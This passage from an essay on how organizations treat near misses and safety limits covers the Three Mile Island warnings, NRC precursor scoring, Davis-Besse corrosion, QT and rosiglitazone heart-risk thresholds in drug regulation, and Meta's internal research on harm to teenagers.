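Bert Dunn, who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo on February 9, 1978. He warned that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its cover of water, with possible damage to the fuel. A week later, he circulated a revised rule based on suggestions from the service staff. That August, Donald Hallman of customer service asked another department to settle whether a full system could damage the pipes or valves. He acknowledged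 that, because of this question, his department had not yet passed on Dunn's advice. When the valve stuck at Three Mile Island almost eight months later, the company had still not sent its customers new instructions.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by John Kemeny, concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks". Nobody seems to have suppressed it, which makes this a clear example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone who received a memo could comment, but no one had the job of deciding, so one unanswered question held up the new rule. Within two weeks of the accident, the NRC told plants with these reactors to keep the pumps running, which suggests the company could have settled the question much sooner.

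Babcock & Wilcox had warnings besides the memos. According to the President's Commission, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, sent the company a report asking how operators would react if the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The company took nine months to answer and did not pass the concern on either.

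### The accident in Pennsylvania

Three Mile Island also had a near miss a year before the accident, when the relief valve on the same reactor stuck open. The plant's owner then added an indicator light to the control room, but it showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The relief valve opened and stuck open, but its indicator light went out, so the operators thought it had closed. They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer and cut back the emergency pumps, as operators at Davis-Besse had done. This time the reactor had been running at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve.

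The plant's procedures required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe behind the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F, because heat there could mean a leak. The temperature had been well above that for weeks, but operators had not closed the valve. The relief valve did not count as "safety-related" equipment, so NRC rules did not require the owner's quality checks to cover it, and they did not.

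The President's Commission believed the Babcock & Wilcox warning could have prevented the accident if people had heeded it. But sending a letter to Three Mile Island might not have been enough. Analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. The reports could take months to reach the training department and then sit there for months more. The department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

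### How the NRC scores a near miss

In 1978, the year before the accident, a committee reviewing the NRC's methods recommended that the agency analyze precursors, events that could have been the first steps toward a severe accident. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979. The program's first major report, on events from 1969 to 1979, came out in June 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering. Like Anthropic's search of its records of AI agent tests in 2026, the report was a count of incidents that had already happened.

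The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works today. Plant owners must report certain failures and shutdowns. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory check 100 to 200 of these reports a year against a list of criteria, such as an emergency shutdown with complications or the failure of a safety system. The list now includes failures of the relief valve on the pressurizer. The staff screen out about 85% of the reports because they meet none of the criteria.

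An NRC analyst then reviews the rest more closely and excludes events in which the damaged equipment could still have done its job, or was out of service for no longer than the plant's rules allow. For the others, the analyst uses a computer model of that plant, which contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. The analyst enters the equipment that failed, considers whether the crew could have repaired or bypassed it, and recalculates the probability of core damage. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

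If an event started with a disturbance such as a loss of power, the NRC calculates the probability that it would have ended in core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, the NRC calculates the added probability of core damage during the time it was broken. An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

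Imagine a plant that has lost its outside electricity. To keep the core cool, it has two diesel generators, each with a 5% chance of failing, and a steam-driven pump with a 4% chance of failing. There is also a 10% chance that outside power will not return in time. Suppose any one of these four would save the core and they fail independently. The probability of core damage is then

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

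One day, the power really does fail and the first generator does not start. The second generator works, and the core is never in trouble. For the calculation, the analyst changes the first 5% to 100% but leaves the second generator at 5%, even though it started. The score is therefore

1 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

This makes the event an important precursor. The crucial step is leaving the second generator's chance of failure at 5% even though it worked that day, because it might have failed. If both generators might share a defect, that chance has to be higher. With a 30% chance that the second one fails too, the score rises to 0.0012, and the NRC would have to tell Congress.

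Suppose the same generator was broken for 90 days, but the outside power never failed. If the plant loses outside power once in 25 years on average, the chance of losing it during those 90 days is about 1%. Multiplying this by the difference between 0.0002 and 0.00001 gives an added risk of 1.9 in a million, so this is a precursor too. If the crew had found the fault after 30 days, the added risk would have been about 0.6 in a million, and the event would not have counted as a precursor.

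### What the scores reveal

The NRC lists 27 events before Three Mile Island, between October 1973 and January 1979, that score at least one in 1,000 by this method. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse is on the list, but surprisingly, at least 21 of the other events scored higher.

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, March 1975: fire damages control cables | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978: false readings delay emergency cooling | 30% |
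| Davis-Besse, December 1977: both emergency feedwater pumps fail in a test | 3% |
| Three Mile Island, April 1978: steam relief valves stick open | 0.6% |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977: pressurizer relief valve sticks open | 0.1% |

So even if the program had existed in 1977, this score alone would probably not have drawn special attention to the incident. Dunn's warning was more useful, because he had identified the operators' mistake and proposed a way to prevent it. However, the list does provide a count of the other dangers that were competing for attention at the time, which is missing for Challenger.

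The thresholds also complicate comparisons between plants. In its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the NRC scored a loss of power at the South Texas plant at four in a million and counted it as a precursor. It scored a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana at six in a million but did not count it. For events that begin with a disturbance, the NRC sets the threshold at one in a million or the risk of a complete loss of normal cooling at that plant, whichever is higher. At Waterford, the threshold is 18 in a million.

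The laboratory screened out 141 of the 165 reports from 2024. The other 24 yielded nine precursors, and an inspection added one more. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period in the program. But two of the 74 account for about 65% of the estimated risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to the level of danger.

About half of the 74 were counted because of inspection findings, so changes to inspections could change the total without making any plant safer or more dangerous. The NRC's recent reforms include changes to its oversight of reactors, and a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly examined the reforms' combined effects.

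### The corroded reactor head

Davis-Besse had another near miss in March 2002. During a shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's head, the six-inch-thick steel lid bolted onto the vessel that holds the core. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten away the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at the bottom of the hole, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

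The industry had considered this danger nine years earlier. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, companies concluded in 1993 that severe corrosion was unlikely because plants would notice a leak first, and the NRC agreed. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers at Davis-Besse had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years in which the coolers had not needed cleaning. The owner, FirstEnergy, thought the reddish-brown deposits came from corrosion in the coolers themselves, not from a leak. It later acknowledged that staff had noticed each problem but had not understood what the problems meant together.

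The NRC's inspectors had also seen boric acid on the reactor head. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the inspectors did not realize its importance and did not fully report it to colleagues who might have. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

After another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect theirs by December 31, 2001, or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to refuel the reactor. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to a compromise, and the inspection took place in mid-February.

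The NRC did calculate the risk before agreeing to the delay. GAO found that the estimate was too low but still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no rules for deciding when a plant must shut down, so it used guidance written for changes to operating licenses. It took more than a year to give its reasons. When GAO recommended written guidance for shutdown decisions, the NRC disagreed.

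The precursor program later scored the condition of the plant at six in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. That figure combines the hole with two other defects, in the emergency pumps and in a screen that debris might have clogged. The score came too late to affect the decision, and such analyses were slow at the time. After November 2004, NRC staff were still analyzing events from fiscal 2003, according to Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

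The delay probably made little difference to the size of the hole, which had been growing for years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same damage a few weeks earlier. The more serious failure was that nobody had looked properly in the years before. In FirstEnergy's own investigation, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein (2002) similarly blamed inadequate inspection of the head for the failure to detect the leaks early.

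Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a comparison written for the US Department of Energy, points out that eroded O-rings and falling foam were much more obviously related to the shuttle accidents than the earlier incidents were to the hole at Davis-Besse. Staff knew the tubes might crack but did not expect a crack to lead to a hole in the lid.

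### Near misses that feel like successes

Psychological experiments help explain why people who survive a near miss may become less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure.

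In the second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone received data about the chance of failure, and some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more likely to take the risk. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to them, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

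Becoming more confident after a near miss can be rational, because survival is some evidence of safety, but the first failure is often much stronger evidence of danger. Suppose a plant has either a good type of valve, which sticks once in 100 openings, or a bad type, which sticks once in ten, and both are equally likely. After the valve sticks once, the probability that it is the bad type rises from 50% to 91%. If the operators then close a backup valve in time, that does not lower the probability.

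The experiments fit the Challenger launch decision well, since Mulloy cited 24 successful flights, including several with damaged seals. They fit Babcock & Wilcox less well, because Kelly and Dunn saw the Davis-Besse incident as a disaster that had almost happened and drew the right conclusion, but the company still did nothing. Participants in an experiment decide alone, within minutes, from a written scenario, and do not have to persuade another department. The experiments therefore show how an individual can misread a near miss, but not how often such a misreading is the reason an organization fails to act.

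### What rocket launches teach

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, studied rocket launches around the world from 1957 to 2004 to see whether organizations themselves learn from failure. Earlier research had often found that organizations improve with experience. Madsen and Desai separated that experience into successes and failures and compared how each related to later performance. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned depended on their previous experience and on the size of the failure.

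One likely reason is that a disaster brings money and attention. Investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews after the loss of Columbia, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, while the stuck valve at Davis-Besse led to a few memos.

But historical data like these can suggest learning where there was none. An organization often does better after an unusually bad run simply because its luck returns to normal. Organizations with the worst records may also stop launching rockets, which leaves the better ones in the data. The study also does not show that an organization needs a disaster to learn, because it compares failures with successes, not with careful investigations of near misses.

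Rocket launches are also unusually easy to judge. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that failures in this industry are high profile and hard to conceal. Many other harms develop slowly or could have several causes, so an organization may not notice that it has failed. Even a record of launch outcomes can hide near misses. The shuttle flights with eroded O-rings were successes if judged only by whether they reached orbit and returned.

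## Heart risks of medicines and the limits set for approval

A new medicine's fatal side effects can go unnoticed because when a patient dies suddenly, the doctor may reasonably blame an existing heart condition. Drug regulators faced this problem twice, first when several ordinary medicines, including a hay fever pill and a heartburn drug, occasionally set off a fatal heart rhythm, and later when a widely used diabetes pill appeared to cause heart attacks in patients who were already prone to them.

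Regulators set a numerical limit for each danger. Since 2005, they have expected companies to test whether a new drug lengthens the QT interval on a heart tracing, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began asking makers of diabetes drugs to rule out a specified increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The FDA withdrew the limit for diabetes drugs in 2020 but still uses the QT limit.

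### The QT interval

An electrical signal triggers each heartbeat. The muscle of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, discharges and contracts, then has to recharge before the next beat. An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows this cycle as a series of lettered waves. The QT interval runs from the start of the Q wave to the end of the T wave, so it covers the discharge and the recharging. After adjustment for heart rate, it usually lasts less than about 450 milliseconds in healthy men and about 460 in healthy women.

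Heart muscle cells recharge by releasing potassium through channels in their membranes. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* (Lester, Paglialunga and Johnson, 2019) explains that many unrelated drugs can block one of these channels, called hERG, by binding inside it. The cells then recharge more slowly and the QT interval lengthens. If some parts of the muscle recover later than others, the electrical signal can circle back and set off torsade de pointes, a fast rhythm that looks like a twisting ribbon on the ECG. Torsade can turn into ventricular fibrillation and kill within minutes.

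The QT interval also shortens when the heart beats faster, so researchers convert each reading to the value they would expect at 60 beats per minute. Fridericia's formula divides the interval by the cube root of the time between beats in seconds, and Bazett's divides it by the square root. The choice of formula can affect the result more than the drug does. Suppose a drug speeds up a volunteer's heart from 60 to 75 beats per minute, and the interval shortens from 390 to 362 milliseconds, as Fridericia's formula predicts. Bazett's formula converts the second reading to 405 milliseconds, so the drug appears to lengthen the interval by 15 milliseconds when it has only raised the heart rate.

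### From case reports to a guideline

Doctors knew for decades that some medicines could dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm before anyone routinely tested new drugs for this risk. In 1964, doctors reported that patients taking quinidine, a drug for irregular heartbeat, had long QT intervals and had fainted from a fast rhythm. The same year, other doctors described abnormal ECGs in 28 patients on the antipsychotic thioridazine, and two deaths. According to *Two Sudden and Unexpected Deaths of Patients with Schizophrenia*, the manufacturer consulted a researcher, Ban, who found similar abnormalities in all six patients he tested on the drug but reportedly could not convince the company that they mattered.

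Hospitals monitored patients who were starting certain heart-rhythm drugs, because torsade was fairly common among them. It was rarer among psychiatric patients, and doctors did nothing systematic for them, as *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* describes. This began to change in the fall of 1989, when physicians at a naval hospital in Maryland recognized torsade in a patient taking terfenadine, one of the first hay fever drugs that did not cause drowsiness.

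Terfenadine blocks hERG channels strongly, but the body normally breaks down nearly all of it before it reaches the heart. The antibiotic erythromycin, the antifungal drug ketoconazole and grapefruit juice can interfere with this breakdown. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that studies of terfenadine alone therefore gave little warning. According to Pater (2005), in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, cardiologists also examined ECGs during the drug's development, allegedly by eye or with calipers, and missed the lengthening of the QT interval. After approving a safer alternative, fexofenadine, the FDA eventually asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine. Fexofenadine is the substance the body makes from terfenadine, and it does not block the channel.

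Even a large study may reveal little about a rare harm, as happened with the heartburn drug cisapride. *Systematic review*, an article on cisapride and related drugs, reports that early data on more than 23,000 patients suggested cisapride was remarkably safe. A study of almost 37,000 patients in Britain and Canada then found no clear link with serious rhythm disorders. But the study's 95% confidence interval, the range of risks compatible with the data, ran from 0.2 to 9.8 times the normal risk. Cisapride left the market worldwide in 2000.

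Ordinary trials are much smaller than that. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no such death, by the same formula as for the kettles. A company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and doctors might attribute that death to something else.

European regulators issued the first guidance on testing non-heart drugs for this risk in 1997, 33 years after the quinidine and thioridazine reports. The delay was probably because torsade seemed to be a problem of heart drugs and very sick patients, until people taking hay fever medicine developed it. The instrument needed to measure the risk already existed, as doctors had been recording ECGs since the 1890s.

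### How the E14 test works

In May 2005, ICH, a joint body of regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States, agreed on a common test in its E14 guideline, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). The test uses the QT interval as a proxy for heart risk, because a change of a few milliseconds shows up in a small group of people long before anyone could count deaths.

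The central experiment is the "thorough QT study", usually done in healthy volunteers. They receive the new drug, often at well above the normal dose to imitate a patient whose body clears it slowly. For comparison, volunteers also take a placebo and a drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds, typically the antibiotic moxifloxacin. Staff record ECGs at set times, especially when the drug's concentration in the blood should be highest, and the people who read them do not know who took what.

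For each time point, the researchers calculate the average change in the corrected QT interval on the drug and subtract the change on placebo. They take the largest of these differences and calculate its one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. The study counts as negative if this bound is below 10 milliseconds.

Regulators become concerned at around 5 milliseconds, because drugs with an average effect no larger than that do not appear to cause torsade. The limit of 10 leaves room for measurement error. If the largest difference is 5 milliseconds with a standard error of 2, the upper bound is 5 + 1.645 × 2 = 8.3, and the study is negative. With the same measured effect but a standard error of 3.5, the bound is 10.8 and the study is positive.

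Imprecise data therefore count against the drug, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch they counted in favor of flying. Researchers include moxifloxacin to check that the study can detect moxifloxacin's known effect. If it cannot, their failure to find an effect of the new drug means little, as with the ECGs from terfenadine's development.

A drug can still be approved after a positive study, but the company has to record more ECGs in later trials, with particular attention to patients at higher risk. Regulators may reject the drug if it lengthens the QT interval substantially, especially if existing treatments work as well. They may also delay or reject a drug if its maker did not investigate the effect properly. Regulators have this flexibility because it is uncertain how well QT lengthening predicts dangerous heart rhythms. ICH considered drugs that add more than 20 milliseconds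 substantially more likely to cause these rhythms, but found the evidence between 5 and 20 inconclusive. Below 5, it could not tell whether the risk was absent or too small to detect.

### The rosiglitazone affair

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia by the company that became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), in 1999. The drug lowered blood sugar, which is also a proxy. Doctors expect lower blood sugar to prevent damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. But a drug could lower blood sugar and still increase the risk of cardiovascular disease, the leading cause of death among people with diabetes.

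John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, raised this concern at conferences and in letters to the FDA in 1999. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), which draws on more than 250,000 pages of documents, recounts that company executives called Buse a "renegade", complained to his superiors and threatened a lawsuit. Tachi Yamada, the head of research, told investigators that he had not meant to intimidate Buse.

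GSK's RECORD trial began in 2000 and involved 4,458 patients. Its planners expected 11% of patients a year to have one of the events the trial counted, but only about 3.5% did. By 2004, GSK knew that RECORD would produce too few events to settle the question of heart safety. Staff discussed another trial, mainly as a response to one that a competitor was running on its own diabetes drug. The advice in one presentation was to start only after the competitor's results were in.

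The company also analyzed trials it had already finished. In the fall of 2005, an analysis of 11,586 patients found that those on rosiglitazone had a statistically significant 29% higher risk of myocardial ischemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle. By the summer of 2006, an update with 14,237 patients put the increase at 31%. Both analyses pooled trials that had assigned patients to treatments at random, so they were stronger evidence than the Senate report's term "observational" suggests. A trial designed from the start to count heart problems would have been stronger still.

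In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis in the New England Journal of Medicine that combined 42 trials and found a 43% higher risk of heart attack in patients taking rosiglitazone. One of the journal's reviewers had leaked the manuscript to GSK, where a statistician saw "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". Moncef Slaoui, then GSK's head of research, told colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable estimates. When the article appeared, GSK announced that it strongly disagreed with the article's conclusions.

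GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia* rejects the charge that the company concealed safety information. According to Drug Discovery and Development, GSK argued that it had voluntarily given the FDA data on heart effects in 2005 and kept the agency up to date. The committee's own documents give GSK's position some support, since they mention a GSK meta-analysis that was on the company's website by June 2007. Slaoui's email also implies that the FDA had its own estimate before Nissen and Wolski published theirs.

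GSK paid for the analyses, which counts against the simplest version of strategic ignorance. Its later conduct fits that explanation better. The company refused to give Nissen data on individual patients unless a GSK statistician did the analysis, and it used the RECORD trial to reassure the public after years of internal doubts about the trial's size. But the FDA had also never stated how large an increase in heart risk it would accept from a diabetes drug, so an estimated increase of 29% did not automatically oblige anyone to act.

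There is still disagreement about how dangerous rosiglitazone was. In RECORD's final results, patients on the drug had 0.99 times the risk of cardiovascular hospitalization or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16. PowerPak's *Cardiovascular Outcome Trials (CVOTs)* notes that critics called the trial underpowered and accused the sponsor of altering data. The result also covers a much broader outcome than heart attacks, so it does not refute Nissen and Wolski. In 2010, the FDA restricted the drug and European regulators suspended it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013 after an independent re-examination of RECORD.

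### What limits of 1.8 and 1.3 cost

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (December 2008) set out how much added heart risk a company had to rule out. It used a risk ratio, the risk on the new drug divided by the risk on the comparison treatment. Before applying for approval, the company should show that the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could still approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterward to show that it was below 1.3. The guidance was formally nonbinding and left room for judgment. For example, a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

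The width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occur during the trial. Call these heart events, and call their total D. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, and if the two groups are the same size and have similar risks, its standard error is about 2/√D. To pass a limit M, the company therefore needs

ln(estimated ratio) + 1.96 × 2/√D < ln(M).

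If the drug is harmless, the true ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, but the estimate will vary by chance. For a 90% chance of passing, the company has to allow another 1.28 standard errors for bad luck. So ln(M) must equal (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√D, which gives

D = 4 × (3.24 / ln(M))².

D is 122 when M = 1.8 and 611 when M = 1.3. The table shows what these values of D imply if 2% of patients have a heart event each year.

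| Upper limit on the risk ratio | Heart events needed | Patient-years of observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 |
| 1.3 | 611 | about 30,600 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | about 231,000 |

The stricter FDA limit thus requires five times as many events as the looser one, or roughly 7,600 patients followed for four years. Most companies could not have run a trial large enough to meet a limit of 1.1. The choice of limit determines the size of the trial, even if the people choosing it don't calculate that size. The formula also explains why the FDA wanted older and sicker patients in these trials, since a group with twice the event rate needs half the patient-years.

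Real trials used figures close to these. The designers of a trial of the diabetes drug empagliflozin took their limit of 1.3 from the FDA guidance, according to *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial*. *Heart failure with insulin degludec versus glargine U100* describes a trial comparing two forms of insulin that was to continue until at least 633 patients had suffered a heart event.

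The first limit alone gave weak protection. With 122 events, a drug passes if its estimated ratio is no higher than about 1.26. A drug that truly raised the risk of heart events by 31%, the increase GSK found for ischemia in 2006, would still have about a 42% chance of passing. With 611 events and a limit of 1.3, its chance would be about 2%. Most of the protection therefore came from the second trial, which could finish years after patients had started taking the drug.

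The rule was also harder to meet for drugs with small risks. If the true ratio were 1.1, a company would need about 1,500 events for the same 90% chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. If the drug slightly protected the heart, with a ratio of 0.9, about 310 would be enough.

### False alarms and unexpected benefits

According to *FDA's insights*, a paper by agency staff (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025), the FDA reviewed 424 reports on QT studies between 2016 and mid-2024, and 70 of them, about one in six, concerned drugs that lengthened the QT interval. The paper also states that no drug has left the US market because of torsade since the FDA adopted the guideline, though the review it cites for this dates from 2013. Drug companies may deserve part of the credit, because they have become better at avoiding molecules that block hERG.

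Some of the molecules companies avoid would probably have been safe. Lester and colleagues say that an abnormal QT interval has modest power to predict dangerous heart rhythms. Ji and colleagues acknowledge a concern among scientists that the focus on QT has led companies to abandon promising drugs, choose inferior ones or overlook other toxic effects. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, warned that false positives would mostly occur in laboratory tests, before a company had spoken to a regulator. Nobody can count the useful medicines lost this way, because a company rarely learns what an abandoned molecule would have done.

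Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2012), in *The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation*, used a model to compare the costs and benefits of E14. They varied several of their assumptions and never obtained a result in favor of the regulation. The main cost was the ECG monitoring of patients who later took drugs that lengthened the QT interval, not the thorough QT study itself.

By contrast, none of the diabetes trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events such as heart attacks by 2020, and some had found that the drug reduced heart risk. These findings led the FDA to approve empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death in people with type 2 diabetes, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control* cites a combined analysis of nine trials of drugs in liraglutide's class, with 69,730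 patients, which found 13% fewer major heart events. Companies had run many of these large trials to rule out harm, and might not have paid for them otherwise.

The trials also showed that a drug could comfortably meet the heart-risk limit and still harm patients in a way the limit did not cover. In *Canagliflozin and Cardiovascular and Renal Events in Type 2 Diabetes*, Neal and Perkovic reported fewer heart events among patients on canagliflozin than on placebo but nearly twice as many amputations, mostly of toes or parts of the foot. The amputation rates were 6.3 per 1,000 patient-years on canagliflozin and 3.4 on placebo, or one additional amputation for about every 345 patient-years of treatment.

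### When to revise or retire a limit

E14 was expected to be revised as evidence accumulated, and regulators have since made the test much cheaper while keeping the 10-millisecond limit. Since 2015, companies have been able to rely on a model that relates the drug's concentration in the blood to the change in the QT interval. The model combines readings from all doses and times, so it needs fewer volunteers. Ji and colleagues found that the median study shrank by 35% to 67%, depending on its design. Companies can also often use ECGs from early dosing trials instead of running a separate study.

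In 2022, regulators began accepting laboratory and animal results to fill certain gaps in the human data. For nirmatrelvir, an ingredient of the Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid, the human evidence came from ten healthy volunteers. The drug levels in their blood were too low for the company to omit the moxifloxacin comparison based on the human data alone. But the drug barely affected hERG channels in the laboratory and did not lengthen the QT interval in monkeys, and the FDA accepted the combined evidence.

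In October 2018, the FDA asked an advisory committee to reconsider each part of its 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs, including both limits. Members wanted enough safety data before approval, but thought later trials should depend on whether the particular drug showed warning signs. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft guidance, withdrew the old rule and said instead that trials should include at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two. At least 1,200 patients should have kidney disease or cardiovascular disease or be over 65.

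These requirements still produce a fair amount of evidence about heart risk. If the comparison group is equally large and 2% of patients have a heart event each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would yield about 160 events across both groups. That is enough for the old limit of 1.8, but only about a quarter of the number needed for 1.3. The FDA gave up the ability to detect moderate risks in every new drug, and it no longer states in advance what increase in risk would be too large.

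A clean record is an ambiguous reason for dropping a safety rule, because it could mean that the rule is unnecessary or that it is working. Companies may have abandoned risky diabetes drugs early because they expected the drugs to fail. The record is also short. By the formula used for the shuttle flights, 16 trials in a row without evidence of harm would still be compatible with one new drug in six being harmful. A drug that works in a new way might also be unlike its predecessors.

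A required test is easier to justify if it still changes decisions. About one QT report in six still identifies a drug that needs closer attention, and the test has become cheap, so there is a fairly strong case for keeping it even though it measures an imperfect proxy. The diabetes trials were expensive, and after more than a decade they had not found the harm they were meant to detect. Their most valuable results were about benefits, which companies now have a commercial reason to look for even if regulators don't require it. The FDA could reasonably conclude that a large trial of every new diabetes drug was no longer worth its cost.

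Under the draft guidance, if early studies of a drug raise a particular concern, the FDA may still require the company to collect a minimum number of relevant events before approval, enough to "exclude a meaningful degree of risk". The agency expects to agree on such cases with the company before the final phase of trials begins.

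## Meta's internal research on harm to its users

Social media companies don't have to show anyone how a new feature affects users' mental health, whereas drug companies must give the FDA evidence that a diabetes drug is safe before selling it in the United States. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied these effects anyway. By May 2020, its staff could draw on nearly 80 internal studies for a single presentation about teenagers.

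School districts and former employees accuse Meta of stopping or restricting some of this research because it feared the results. That would be strategic ignorance, but Meta denies doing it. Lawsuits have made many internal documents public, so outsiders can examine the accusation unusually closely. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose many of the passages that journalists quote, and the full records might give a different impression.

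### The Instagram studies

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving Meta, then called Facebook. Some described studies from 2019 and 2020 that used interviews, focus groups and surveys of teenagers on Instagram. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. According to the Journal, senior executives had reviewed the research, and staff had cited it in a presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

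Meta replied that the press had misread the studies. Some relied on only 40 teenagers, and the 32% referred only to girls who already had problems with body image. On eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, Meta said that girls who struggled were more likely to find Instagram helpful than harmful. These objections are fair, but they also weaken the reassuring results. A teenager who reports feeling worse after using Instagram can't observe how she would have felt without it.

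Researchers finished these studies and circulated them inside the company, so the dispute is about what Meta told everyone else. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying publicly in 2021 that the research he had seen showed social apps "can have positive mental health benefits". This suggests that Meta kept its findings secret.

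Meta measured other dangers too. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, cites an internal document from June 2019 reporting that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual abuse, belonged to teenagers. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people are asleep. Meta could have repeated such measurements for each new version of its recommendation system and set a limit.

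Meta's published enforcement reports instead estimate how common rule-breaking content is. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that the reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems, and that teenagers cannot learn from them how often users actually encounter those problems. An experience can also be common even when the published percentage is low. If one view in 10,000 showed content that breaks the rules on self-harm, the published figure would be 0.01%, but a teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one such post that week.

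### Project Mercury

Surveys like Instagram's record what users believe about an app. In a deactivation study, researchers have some people stop using the app and compare them with others who continue. If the researchers choose at random who stops, a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of stopping.

Meta began planning a study called Project Mercury in 2019. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that it was to cover political polarization, news habits, well-being and daily social interactions. Firstpost describes a plan for random samples of users to pause their use for up to a month. Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen, and their first result, in 2020, was that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

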